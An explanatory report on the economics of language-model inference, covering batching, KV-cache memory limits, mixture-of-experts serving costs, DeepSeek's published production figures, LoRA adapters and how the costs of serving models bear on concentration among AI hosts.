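# Economies of scale in AI inference and the centralization of AI deployment

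## What running a language model involves and who runs it

A large language model is a program that continues text. An organization trains it once, at great expense, and people then use it many millions of times a day. This use is called inference. Inference has strong economies of scale because a machine that answers hundreds of people at once produces each word far more cheaply than the same machine answering one person. Firms therefore have a reason to run models in large data centers for many customers, and customers have a reason not to run the models themselves. Whoever runs a model can usually also change its behavior, read what people ask it and cut users off. How much the economics of inference concentrate that power depends partly on how the machines work and partly on who owns and operates them.

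### From prompt to answer

Language models process text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. A model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has eight billion of them. At two bytes per weight, they take up 16 gigabytes, according to a table in Patel and Singh's (2026) survey, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

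Suppose someone pastes in a long email and asks for a summary. In the first phase, called prefill, the machine runs all the tokens of the prompt through the weights in a single pass, however long the prompt is, and produces the first token of the answer. In the second phase, called decode, it produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Each step needs another pass through the weights, so a summary of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

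To produce a new token, the model uses two sets of numbers, "keys" and "values", computed for every earlier token. Recomputing them at each step would be very wasteful, so the machine stores them in what is called the KV cache. The cache grows with every token of prompt and answer, and each conversation needs its own. Patel and Singh calculate that for Llama 3 8B it takes about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens it would take 17.2 gigabytes, more than the model's own weights. The cache's size also depends heavily on the model's design. The Chinese developer DeepSeek compresses the cache. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by its engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), reports 70 kilobytes per token for their model, against 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

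### Why decoding is limited by memory

Most data center inference runs on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications in parallel. Three properties of a GPU matter for inference. Its arithmetic speed is the number of operations it can do per second. Its memory capacity determines how many weights and how much KV cache it can hold. Its memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can move this data from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

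Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, a data-center GPU from 2022, lists 80 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and about 990 trillion operations per second on two-byte numbers, without using a shortcut that skips certain zeros. When this chip runs Llama 3 8B for a single user, for example, reading the 16 gigabytes of weights takes 4.8 milliseconds. Each token needs about two operations per weight, or 16 billion in all, which take 0.016 milliseconds. During decode, reading therefore takes roughly 300 times as long as arithmetic, and the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. During prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, the chip still reads the weights once, in 4.8 milliseconds, but does 16 milliseconds of arithmetic.

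These figures are idealized, but the pattern is not in dispute. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as usually limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory. Prices follow the same pattern. Reiner Pope, a former Google engineer who runs the chip startup MatX, said in a Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, that providers have tended to charge three to five times as much for an output token as for an input token. He took this as a sign that decoding is limited by bandwidth.

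A machine can read the model's weights once per step and use them for many conversations, so sharing a machine lowers the cost per token. But it has to read each user's KV cache separately, and each additional cache takes up more memory.

Better chips have not removed the memory bandwidth bottleneck. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, calculate that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening. Pope says the ratio between the two has stayed fairly stable over the last few generations of chips. They may both be right, because they cover different periods and different kinds of arithmetic (Ma and Patterson count 64-bit operations, which language models do not need), but neither finds that bandwidth is catching up. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the price per gigabyte of the fast memory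 in data-center chips also rose by about a third from 2023 to 2025.

Large operators can buy and arrange hardware to suit the workload. *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for a personal AI computer, notes that data centers commonly run prefill and decode on separate groups of machines, whereas a personal computer often has to run both on the same chip.

### Dense models and mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its weights for every token it produces. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, uses all 405 billion. Doubling the number of weights in a dense model therefore roughly doubles both the amount of data read and the arithmetic done for each token.

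A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model avoids part of this. The best-documented example is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Within a layer, many of the weights are divided into separate blocks called "experts". A small component called the router scores each expert for the token, and only the highest-scoring experts process it. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256 experts for each token, plus a shared expert that processes every token, which comes to about one eighteenth of the model. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion operations per token in training DeepSeek-V3, compared with 2,448 billion for the dense Llama model, even though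 the Llama model is smaller.

The saving does not extend to memory capacity. The next token may need any of the experts, so all 671 billion weights have to stay loaded. Even at one byte per weight, they need more memory than eight H100s have, before counting any KV cache. An MoE model thus needs the memory of a very large model but the arithmetic of a much smaller one, and it needs a lot of traffic to keep its many experts busy. The research group Epoch AI's rule of thumb for fast decoding of short texts is that a model using one eighth of its experts at a time costs about as much to run as a dense model half its total size. An estimate based only on the number of active weights would be much too low.

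### The parties

Several organizations can stand between the chip and the user who types a request. The chip owner buys the hardware. A cloud company rents out computing capacity, usually on chips it owns. The developer trains the model, and the host runs it for others. An aggregator gives customers a single point of access to many hosts and models; the largest is OpenRouter. An application company builds a product, such as a coding assistant, on top of a model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin et al., 2025) describes a supply chain of creators, inference providers and aggregators, and notes that some companies occupy several positions in it. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centers, trains the Gemini models, hosts them and puts them into its own products.

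Who can host a model depends on who has access to its weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, subject to its license. Meta and DeepSeek have released such models, and specialist hosts such as Together AI compete to serve them. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer and the partners it chooses, so a closed model can still have several hosts. Demirer and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude models are available from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from this since a renegotiation in April 2026.

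Three arrangements recur:

| | Closed model, served by its developer | Open-weight model at an outside host | Local use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who runs it | Developer | Host | User |
| Who owns the chips | Usually a cloud company | Host or cloud company | User |
| Who stands between host and user | The developer's own product, or an outside application | Often an aggregator, an application or both | Nobody, or an application on the user's machine |

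In the first arrangement, the developer and host are the same company, which also provides the application in a product like ChatGPT. Local use involves no cloud company, outside host or aggregator. The developer only supplies the model file. It cannot see the conversations, and it cannot change the model unless the user installs a new version.

Ownership of AI chips is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that most leading developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI, for example, mostly rents them under long contracts. Concentration in one layer of the supply chain is therefore a poor guide to concentration in the others, and "a few firms" could refer to chip owners, companies that host models,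 or developers.

### Scale, and two claims to keep apart

Economies of scale exist where an operator's average cost per unit falls as it produces more. These savings usually run out at some point, which economists call the minimum efficient scale. For inference, this is the smallest size at which an operator reaches roughly the lowest cost per token. It limits how many efficient operators the market can support. For example, there is room for two if each needs half of all traffic, and there could be a thousand if each needs a thousandth.

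The savings from handling more inference requests at once eventually stop. Erdil (2025) shows in *Inference Economics of Language Models* that, for a simple case, the cost per token stops falling beyond a certain number of simultaneous requests, and the operator does better to start a second copy of the model on another machine. In his lecture, Pope roughly estimates this limit for a large MoE model at 2,000 simultaneous conversations, or 128,000 tokens per second. He recalled that Google had announced Gemini traffic in the hundreds of millions of tokens per second, and estimated the limit at a thousandth of that.

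The estimate wrongly assumes that DeepSeek-V3 uses 32 of its 256 experts for each token instead of eight. With the model's actual proportions, 37 billion active weights out of 671 billion, the same formula gives about 5,400 conversations and 350,000 tokens per second, which is nearly three times the original estimate but still well under one percent of Gemini's traffic. The threshold also applies to each model separately, because users of different models cannot share a reading of the weights, so a host offering ten large models needs enough customers for each one.

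Two claims therefore need separate evidence: that inference moves into data centers, because a machine with one user wastes most of its capacity, and that a few firms come to control it. If the minimum efficient scale is small, nearly all inference could take place in data centers while hundreds of hosts compete for it. Control could also be concentrated when models run locally, since one company could supply and update the model on a billion phones.

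The second claim could also come true for reasons that have little to do with the cost of serving tokens. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 30% of the computing capacity added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50% of what the industry adds in 2027. He says that they can outbid everyone else because customers pay so much for their models, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt of capacity that costs $10 to 15 million. But he also thinks it is fairly simple to get a rack of GPUs, offer an open-weight model on OpenRouter and take in more than the hardware costs. If both points are right, having the best model drives concentration, and small hosts can still serve other models at a profit. The forecast for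 2028 is an extrapolation, and it covers training as well as inference. Epoch AI agrees that the leading developers' share is growing but stresses how much AI computing they do not use.

Ten cases test the two claims and their consequences. Five concern cost: a 70-billion-parameter model on one GPU, DeepSeek's production service, a very large model on desktop hardware, small models on laptops and phones, and the market of hosts on OpenRouter. Two concern control over behavior: one open-weight model served by several hosts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. The last three concern who can monitor use: Anthropic's detection of a cyber-espionage campaign, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, and proposals to make cloud providers check their customers.

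## A 70-billion-parameter model on one GPU: how batching cuts the cost

Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, fits on a single H100 if each weight takes one byte. If the GPU rents for $2 an hour, a sole user would pay almost $12 for a million output tokens. In 2024 the host Fireworks sold the same model's output for 90 cents per million tokens, at about three times the speed, according to market data that Erdil cites. A host can charge so little because many customers share its GPUs.

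### How the cost falls as the batch grows

The requests that a machine processes together in one step are called a batch. Erdil starts with the simplest case: a dense model on one GPU, with conversations so short that the KV cache hardly matters. The cost then depends on five quantities:

- N, the number of weights in the model
- p, the number of bytes per weight
- B, the GPU's memory bandwidth in bytes per second
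- C, its arithmetic speed in operations per second
- b, the number of requests in the batch

Each decode step produces one token for every request in the batch. The GPU has to read all the weights once, which takes pN/B seconds however many requests there are. It also has to do two operations per weight for each request, a multiplication and an addition, which takes 2Nb/C seconds. It can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the step takes:

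time per step = max( pN/B , 2Nb/C )

The step yields b tokens, so the GPU time per token is

time per token = max( pN/(bB) , 2N/C )

The first term shrinks as the batch grows, and the second stays the same. They are equal at the break-even batch, which Erdil calls b*:

b* = pC/(2B)

Below b*, an extra request adds no time to the step in this model, and therefore no cost, because the GPU has to read the weights anyway and has spare arithmetic capacity. Above b*, each extra request lengthens the step, and the cost per token stops falling.

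Model size cancels out of the formula, so b* is the same for a dense model with 7 billion weights as for one with 700 billion. On an H100, the number of bytes per weight doesn't affect b* either, because the chip reads one-byte weights twice as fast as two-byte weights and also does arithmetic on them twice as fast.

For Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights, N is 70 billion and p is 1. Erdil's round figures for the H100 are 3.3 terabytes per second for B and 2,000 trillion operations per second for C. Reading the weights once takes 70 billion / 3.3 trillion seconds, or about 21 milliseconds. A lone user gets about 47 tokens per second and, at $2 an hour, pays about $11.80 per million tokens. At the break-even batch of about 300 users, who share each read, the cost would be about $0.04 per million tokens.

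The formula holds up reasonably well in practice. Mittal, Gubrani and Kakollu (2026), in *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization*, timed a model's last matrix multiplication, which scores every possible next token. On an A100, the H100's predecessor, they predicted that arithmetic would become the bottleneck at a batch size of 183, and found that the switch happened between 256 and 512. On the smaller A10G, they predicted 117 and found it between 128 and 256. They attribute the difference to the data the GPU has to move in addition to the weights.

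### One GPU runs out of memory first

The weights take up 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, which leaves at most 10 for the KV cache. For every token of a conversation, each of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers stores eight sets of 128 numbers for the keys and another eight for the values. At two bytes per number, that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 0.33 megabytes. A conversation of 1,000 tokens needs a third of a gigabyte, so about 30 fit.

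With 30 users, each step reads the weights and 30 caches, about 80 gigabytes in all, which takes 24 milliseconds. Each user still gets 41 tokens per second, and the cost is about $0.45 per million tokens. That is 26 times cheaper than giving one user the whole GPU, but more than ten times the theoretical minimum. Longer conversations are much more expensive to serve because fewer fit in memory. At 10,000 tokens each, only three fit, and the cost rises to about $4.50 per million tokens.

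The solution is to spread the model over several GPUs. Three H100s have 240 gigabytes, enough for one copy of the weights and 300 conversations of 1,000 tokens. If the GPUs divided the work perfectly, a million tokens would cost a little under 10 cents. Most of that is for reading the KV cache. Each new token requires reading 1,000 tokens' worth, which takes a tenth of a millisecond and adds about 5.5 cents per million tokens however large the batch is.

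Splitting the work across GPUs also causes delays, because the GPUs have to wait while they exchange intermediate results several times in each layer. In the full model, Erdil includes these delays and assumes that an H100 achieves 75% of its official bandwidth and 70% of its official arithmetic speed. Erdil also includes speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. In Erdil's estimate, a host of Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights would use seven H100s, serve 136 requests at once at 107 tokens per second each, and pay $0.27 per million tokens. Cheaper setups exist, but Erdil picked this one by assuming that customers pay a lot extra for speed, which fits the prices that hosts actually charged.

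### Keeping the batch full

These calculations assume that 30 or 136 requests are always in progress. Real requests arrive at irregular times, and their answers vary in length from a word to several pages. Early serving systems collected a batch and ran it until the longest answer was complete before starting the next one. New requests had to wait for the whole batch to finish, and the GPU wasted work on answers that had already ended.

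Orca, a system published in 2022, fixed this by changing the batch after every step, a method now called continuous batching. A finished request leaves the batch at once and a waiting one takes its place. If there is room, a new request waits at most one step.

Serving systems still wasted memory because they kept each request's KV cache in one continuous block. They could not know how long an answer would be, so they reserved enough space for the longest one allowed, for example 2,048 tokens. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, found that only 20 to 38% of the memory reserved for the cache held data. For Llama 3 70B on one H100, this much waste would leave room for only 6 to 11 conversations instead of 30 and raise the cost to between $1.10 and $2.

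Their solution borrows from the way operating systems manage memory. It divides the cache into small blocks, each with room for a fixed number of tokens, and allocates them as an answer grows. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, and a table records their locations. Requests that begin with the same text can share blocks. Kwon and colleagues' system, vLLM, handled two to four times as many requests as earlier systems, including Orca, at the same speed for the user.

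Scattering the cache can slow down the attention calculation, the step that uses the keys and values. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) reports that it slowed one widely used attention program by up to 37% during prefill and 12% during decode, and proposes a way to allocate memory on demand without scattering the cache. But the gain from larger batches is usually much bigger than this loss, and vLLM still uses both paged memory and continuous batching by default. vLLM is also free and open source, so a small host can batch requests with much the same software as a large one.

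### Measured costs

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how the cost per token depends on traffic. The main experiment used H100s with 96 gigabytes of memory, at Microsoft's list price of $6.98 per GPU-hour, and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, which is dense, and the mixture-of-experts models Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B. Patil ran each with one-byte and two-byte weights and sent between 1 and 200 requests per second, with 512 tokens of prompt and 256 tokens of answer each. The results for Llama with two-byte weights were:

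| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | $1.54 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |
| 200 | $0.31 | 3.7 seconds |

At one request per second, each answer took less than two seconds, so the GPU usually had only one or two requests in progress. Between that rate and full load, the cost per token fell by a factor of 24 for this model, and by factors of 17.5 to 36.3 across the six combinations of model and precision. On A100s, it fell by factors of 7.0 to 11.4.

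The exact ratios should not be taken too seriously, because they depend on the request rate at which the experiment starts. At one request per second, the GPU produces about 255 tokens per second whatever the model, because that is all users request. The ratio therefore measures how much more the GPU could produce at full load, and it is lower on the A100 because that chip reaches its limit sooner. At one request every ten seconds, the cost would have been ten times higher than at one per second.

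The figure of $11.80 per million tokens for Llama 3 70B assumes that the GPU generates text for its one user around the clock. Someone who rents the GPU continuously at $2 an hour but sends it only 100 requests a day, with answers of 256 tokens, would pay about $1,900 per million tokens. Most of the cost difference between private and shared use comes from the hours when the private GPU is idle.

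Patil used random text as prompts and switched off speculative decoding and the reuse of shared prompt text, so the costs at full load are higher than a well-run service's would be. The pattern still held in several variations, and the gap between light and heavy traffic was even wider with requests of mixed length.

### Fast and delayed service

In Erdil's simplest case, shrinking the batch below b* does not make answers faster, because every step still takes as long as one read of the weights. In practice, a smaller batch does speed up answers, because the GPU has fewer caches to read. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found in *Punica* that going from one request to 32 lengthened a decode step from 11 to 13 milliseconds when the texts were short, and from 17 to 34 milliseconds when they were longer. With the longer texts, each user gets half the speed, but a token costs one sixteenth as much.

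To go much faster, an operator has to spread the weights over more GPUs, so that each reads a smaller part. The GPUs then spend a growing share of their time exchanging results, and a smaller batch keeps those exchanges short. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights can reach at most 189 tokens per second, which would take 24 H100s. That is less than twice the speed of the seven-GPU setup for more than three times the hardware, with far fewer users to pay for it.

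Providers now let customers choose between speed and price. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page in late November 2026, a million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 cost $40 at normal speed and $80 in "fast mode", which is up to 2.5 times faster. Customers who can wait pay $20. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices for that model in the same proportions, with $50 for normal speed, $100 for fast mode and $25 for delayed processing.

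These prices are only a rough guide to costs. When Anthropic introduced fast mode in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed (Willison, 2026). Fast mode now costs twice the normal price, but companies do not publish how much of such a change comes from better engineering rather than competition. A private machine would cost many times more than a shared one. Since fast-mode customers pay only double the normal price, they are almost certainly still sharing machines.

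Promising fast responses also raises operators' costs, because they have to run the machine below full load to keep the promise. Patil calculated the cost of promising that 99% of requests get their first token within 0.3 seconds, and that each later token takes no more than 50 milliseconds. This raised the cost per token by 13 to 91%, depending on the model and precision.

Delayed processing is cheap because no user is waiting for the reply, so the operator can run very full batches, and can run them at night when other traffic is low. The blogger mlechner argues in *The Economics of LLM Inference* (February 2026) that filling such idle hours gives the leading developers a lasting advantage. An H100 cost $6.88 an hour on demand from Amazon at the time, but probably little more than $1 on a three-year contract. The contract only pays off for a company that can keep the chip busy. OpenAI and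 Anthropic can switch to training and experiments at night. A host with dozens of models can hope that demand for them peaks at different times, but a company that runs one model for its own staff has no other work to run when demand is low.

If this is right, economies of scale continue well beyond b* and favor the largest firms. The reasoning is plausible, but mlechner gives no figures for how busy any of these companies keep their chips. Smaller hosts can also fill some of the same hours by offering discounts for delayed processing.

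### Where the savings stop

Past b*, serving more users takes more copies of the model and doesn't make tokens cheaper. In Patil's measurements, Llama's cost per token barely changed beyond 50 requests per second, while the wait for the first token grew from 0.4 to 3.7 seconds. The limit is less sharp for long conversations, because the cost of reading the KV cache sets a floor on the cost per token well before arithmetic does. But the remaining savings soon become small. In the idealized example with 1,000-token conversations, going from 30 users to 300 saves about 35 cents per million tokens, and going from 300 to 600 saves two cents.

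A larger machine does not lower the cost per token either, once the model and its caches fit. Patil ran Mixtral on two A100s and then on four. Output rose by a third while the rent doubled, so each token cost 50% more. Two separate pairs would have produced more tokens for the same rent.

A dense model of this size can be served efficiently at a modest scale. Erdil's seven-GPU setup costs $14 an hour and needs 136 requests in progress at all times. A household or small office could not generate nearly that many, so they have a strong reason to use somebody else's machine. But a company with a few hundred users active at any moment can batch as efficiently as one with a million users. Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches, as DeepSeek's service illustrates, and how many firms can fill them depends on the hosting market.

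### Customized models lose the benefit, and adapters restore it

Only requests that use the same weights can share a read from memory. Suppose a bank retrains Llama 3 70B on its own documents and changes all 70 billion weights. The new model needs its own 70 gigabytes of memory, and no other customer's requests can join its batch. If the bank uses an H100 at $2 an hour and has two requests in progress on average, it pays about $6 per million tokens, compared with $0.45 for a customer of the standard model on a GPU with 30 users.

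Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. A layer's weights form a large matrix W with, say, 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapter consists of two thin matrices: U, with 4,096 rows and perhaps 16 columns, and V, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product UV has the same shape as W, so the customized layer uses W + UV. In this example, U and V together have 131,072 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W. Chen and colleagues put the size of a typical adapter at 0.1 to 1% of the model.

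An operator could add UV to W in advance and store the result, but each customer would then need a separate full-size model again. The operator can instead keep W and UV separate, because the layer's output for an input x, x(W + UV), equals xW + xUV. The larger calculation, xW, uses the same weights for every customer, so the GPU can read W once for the whole batch. It then computes the smaller one, xUV, with each customer's own adapter and adds the two results.

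Two research groups built systems of this kind in late 2023. Chen and colleagues' Punica produced 12 times as many tokens as existing systems when requests were for many different adapters, but took 2 milliseconds longer per token. It can load a new adapter onto the GPU in about 2 milliseconds, so it only has to keep the adapters in use on the GPU.

In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested how many customers' adapters could share one copy of a model. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one A100, their system handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. When they ran a separate full copy for each customer, the same GPU handled 2.04 requests per second with five customers and ran out of memory at 100. For a single customer, merging the adapter into the weights was faster.

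The recovery is incomplete, because adapters in use take up memory that the KV cache could use. On the H100 with Llama 3 70B, an adapter 0.1% the size of the model takes up 70 megabytes, and one 1% the size takes up 700. The 10 free gigabytes hold 30 conversations without adapters. If every user had their own adapter, that memory would hold about 25 conversations with the smaller adapters but only nine with the larger ones. Sheng and colleagues tested thousands of adapters only on much smaller models. An adapter is also limited in what it can change, so a customer who wants to change a model extensively may still need a separate copy.

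Commercial prices suggest that large providers share machines in a similar way. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists a customized GPT-4.1 at 1.5 times the standard model's price per token, and a customized o4-mini at about 3.6 times the price of the standard o4-mini. The page does not explain how OpenAI runs the customized models, but these markups are far too small to cover the cost of a dedicated GPU with a handful of users.

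Batching thus gives customers a reason to use the same weights as everyone else, or at least the same base model with a small adapter. An adapter only works with the model it was made for, so its owner depends on whoever runs that model. OpenAI is winding down its customization service, which no longer accepts new users. Existing customers can use their customized models only until OpenAI retires the base models.

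## DeepSeek's production service: why sparse models need thousands of users

A dense model with 70 billion weights is cheap to run once a few hundred people use it at the same time. Most of the largest open-weight models are now mixture-of-experts models, which need far more users to be cheap to run because two users' requests mostly use different weights. DeepSeek-V3 is a good model for studying this because DeepSeek published how it serves the model and what a day of service cost, and other groups have since run it on their own machines.

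### Why a few extra users save little

Suppose DeepSeek-V3's router chooses evenly among the 256 experts in a layer. Since each token goes to eight of them, it skips a given expert with probability 31/32, and all b tokens in a batch skip it with probability (31/32)^b. The machine has to read every expert that at least one token needs, so in an average step it reads this share of the expert weights:

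share read = 1 − (31/32)^b

The experts hold about 654 of the model's 671 billion weights. Every token uses the remaining 17 billion, most of which belong to the attention calculation. At one byte per weight, the amount of data the machine reads for each token it produces is as follows, with a dense model of 37 billion weights for comparison:

| Requests in the batch | Share of expert weights read | Average tokens per expert | Gigabytes read per token | Same for the dense model |
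|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.03 | 37 | 37 |
| 8 | 22% | 0.25 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 32 | 64% | 1 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 98% | 4 | 5.2 | 0.29 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 32 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

A lone user benefits from this sparsity because the machine reads 37 gigabytes per token instead of 671. A computer with enough memory can therefore run the model about as fast as a dense model one eighteenth the size. But sharing that computer with a few other people brings little gain. With 32 users, the machine reads 97% less per token than with one user if the model is dense, but only 63% less if it is DeepSeek-V3. With 128 users, the machine reads nearly all of DeepSeek-V3 at every step, yet each expert handles only about four tokens.

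Keeping an H100 busy takes about 300 tokens per read for each expert, which requires a batch of 9,600 requests. The whole-model figure of 5,400 is lower because it includes the weights that every token uses. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, also concludes that a host needs significantly more users for the same economy of scale, because the amount of data read at first grows almost in proportion to the batch.

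LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) found that routing is uneven in practice, with a small subset of experts getting heavy use while most get little. Small batches therefore use fewer different experts than the formula predicts, so a few users save slightly more than the table suggests. In large batches, the heavily used experts become a bottleneck.

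### How DeepSeek fills its experts

DeepSeek described its service in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub in early 2025. R1 is a version of V3 with the same size and structure that reasons at length before it answers. Both models ran on H800s, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Each server, called a node, held eight GPUs.

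The main technique is expert parallelism, which spreads the experts over many GPUs. For decode, DeepSeek used groups of 18 nodes, or 144 GPUs. Each layer has 256 experts plus 32 duplicates, 288 in total, so each GPU holds two per layer. Each GPU also holds its own copy of the weights that all tokens use, and the KV caches of its own conversations. At each layer, a GPU computes attention for its conversations, sends each token's intermediate result to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, and receives their outputs. Each expert therefore gets tokens from users across all 144 GPUs.

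Spreading the experts across more GPUs also frees memory on each one. Two experts per layer take up about 5 gigabytes and the common weights another 17, which leaves up to 58 of an H800's 80 gigabytes for KV caches. If only 16 GPUs shared the experts, each would need 41 gigabytes for them and have 22 left. With more room for caches, each GPU can serve more conversations, so the experts receive more tokens.

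DeepSeek runs prefill on separate machines, in groups of only four nodes. Prefill needs fewer GPUs because a single long prompt already contains thousands of tokens to divide among the experts. A prefill machine computes the KV cache for a prompt and sends it over the network to a decode machine, which generates the answer. LMSYS explains that if the same machines did both jobs, new prompts would keep interrupting answers in progress.

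All the GPUs in a group exchange results at every layer, so one overloaded GPU delays the rest. DeepSeek balances the number and length of the prompts and conversations that each GPU handles, and uses the 32 duplicates to relieve the busiest experts. In LMSYS's tests, better placement of experts raised output by a factor of 1.5 in prefill and 2.5 in decode. Balancing the load gets harder as the number of GPUs grows, but larger batches help because random variation in the choice of experts averages out.

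The exchanges between GPUs also take time. To hide the delay, DeepSeek splits each batch in two, so the GPUs can compute one half while the results for the other travel over the network. This only works with heavy traffic. LMSYS found that splitting batches raised decode output by about a quarter with 256 conversations per GPU, but lowered it by 27% with 32, because small half-batches use the chip inefficiently.

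DeepSeek also saves a lot by reusing its work on prompts that begin with text it has already processed. In a long chat, each new message is sent with all the earlier ones, and many applications put the same instructions in front of every request. DeepSeek keeps the KV caches for such text on disk and loads them instead of recomputing them. On the day for which it published figures, 56.3% of input tokens came from this cache. Each prefill node handled 73,700 tokens per second but had to compute only about 32,000 of them. At that rate, the service would have needed around 120 more nodes without the cache, raising its total cost by about half.

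Only part of this saving is an economy of scale, because someone with a private machine can also store the earlier turns of their own chats. But a service has to process an application's standard instructions only once for all of its users, and with steady traffic it is more likely to reuse a stored cache soon. DeepSeek did not publish how much each kind of reuse contributes. It passed on much of the saving to customers, charging $0.14 per million cached input tokens for R1 and $0.55 per million uncached ones.

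At night, when traffic falls, DeepSeek moves nodes from inference to research and training. The service used 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average, so paying for 278 around the clock would have cost 23% more. The advantage that mlechner sees in filling idle hours is much smaller in this case than the savings from batching.

### One day of traffic

In 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025, the service took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a cost of $87,072 for the day. If it had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have earned $562,027, more than six times that cost.

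DeepSeek's real revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, customers got discounts at night, and people who used the website or app paid nothing. The cost figure covers only the GPUs, not staff or model training.

Dividing the whole cost by the number of output tokens gives about $0.52 per million. This overstates the cost of writing answers, because many of the nodes were processing prompts. On average, a decode node produced 14,800 tokens per second and a prefill node processed 73,700. At those rates, the day's traffic would have needed about 131 decode nodes and 96 prefill nodes, which matches the reported total. Splitting the cost in that proportion gives about $0.30 per million output tokens and $0.06 per million input tokens.

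The same figures indicate roughly how large an efficient service has to be. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a decode node was serving about 700 conversations at once and a group of 18 nodes about 12,700. That is roughly 400 tokens per expert, or 200 in each half-batch, close to the 300 an H100 needs. One group and its share of the prefill machines come to about 31 nodes, or 250 GPUs, which rent for $4.4 million a year.

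DeepSeek had enough traffic for about seven of these. A competitor with a seventh of its traffic could have reached nearly the same cost per token, apart from whatever it lost on caching and at night. That much traffic is a high threshold for a company that wants to run the model for its own staff, but a fairly low one for a firm that sells inference to the public.

### The same model on 96 H100s

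By May 2025, the SGLang developers had reproduced most of this system on 12 nodes of eight H100s each, which Atlas Cloud provided. They used several programs that DeepSeek had released, and published their own code and instructions. With 2,000-token prompts, each decode node produced about 22,300 tokens per second, and LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens.

That figure matches a rent of $2 per GPU-hour for the decode machines alone, so it is comparable to DeepSeek's $0.30, not its $0.52. LMSYS also tested under easier conditions. DeepSeek's conversations averaged almost 5,000 tokens, and its users got answers about twice as fast as in the LMSYS test. LMSYS tested prefill and decode separately, each as if the other had unlimited capacity, and arranged the experts to suit the test data, whereas DeepSeek had to handle whatever its users sent.

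LMSYS also compared expert parallelism with the usual alternative, tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and works on every token. For the tensor-parallel runs, the team divided the 12 nodes into six pairs, each with its own copy of the model. The expert-parallel system produced 5.2 times as many tokens in decode and processed prompts up to 3.3 times as fast. LMSYS attributes most of the decode gain to batches four times as large, which fit in memory because each GPU held fewer weights.

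So an outside team needed about two months to get close to DeepSeek's performance, and other hosts could then use the team's code for free. But they still needed the traffic, because the decode test ran on 72 GPUs with 256 conversations each, or more than 18,000 at once.

### How much more a single server costs

Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, estimate a much larger gap between small and large operators. They assume that a node of eight H100s costs $350,000 and lasts two years, or $21 an hour including electricity. If it serves DeepSeek-R1 to 16 users at 17 tokens per second each, it produces about a million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $21. Using LMSYS's decode rate for a 96-GPU cluster, they get $0.26 per million, about one-eightieth as much.

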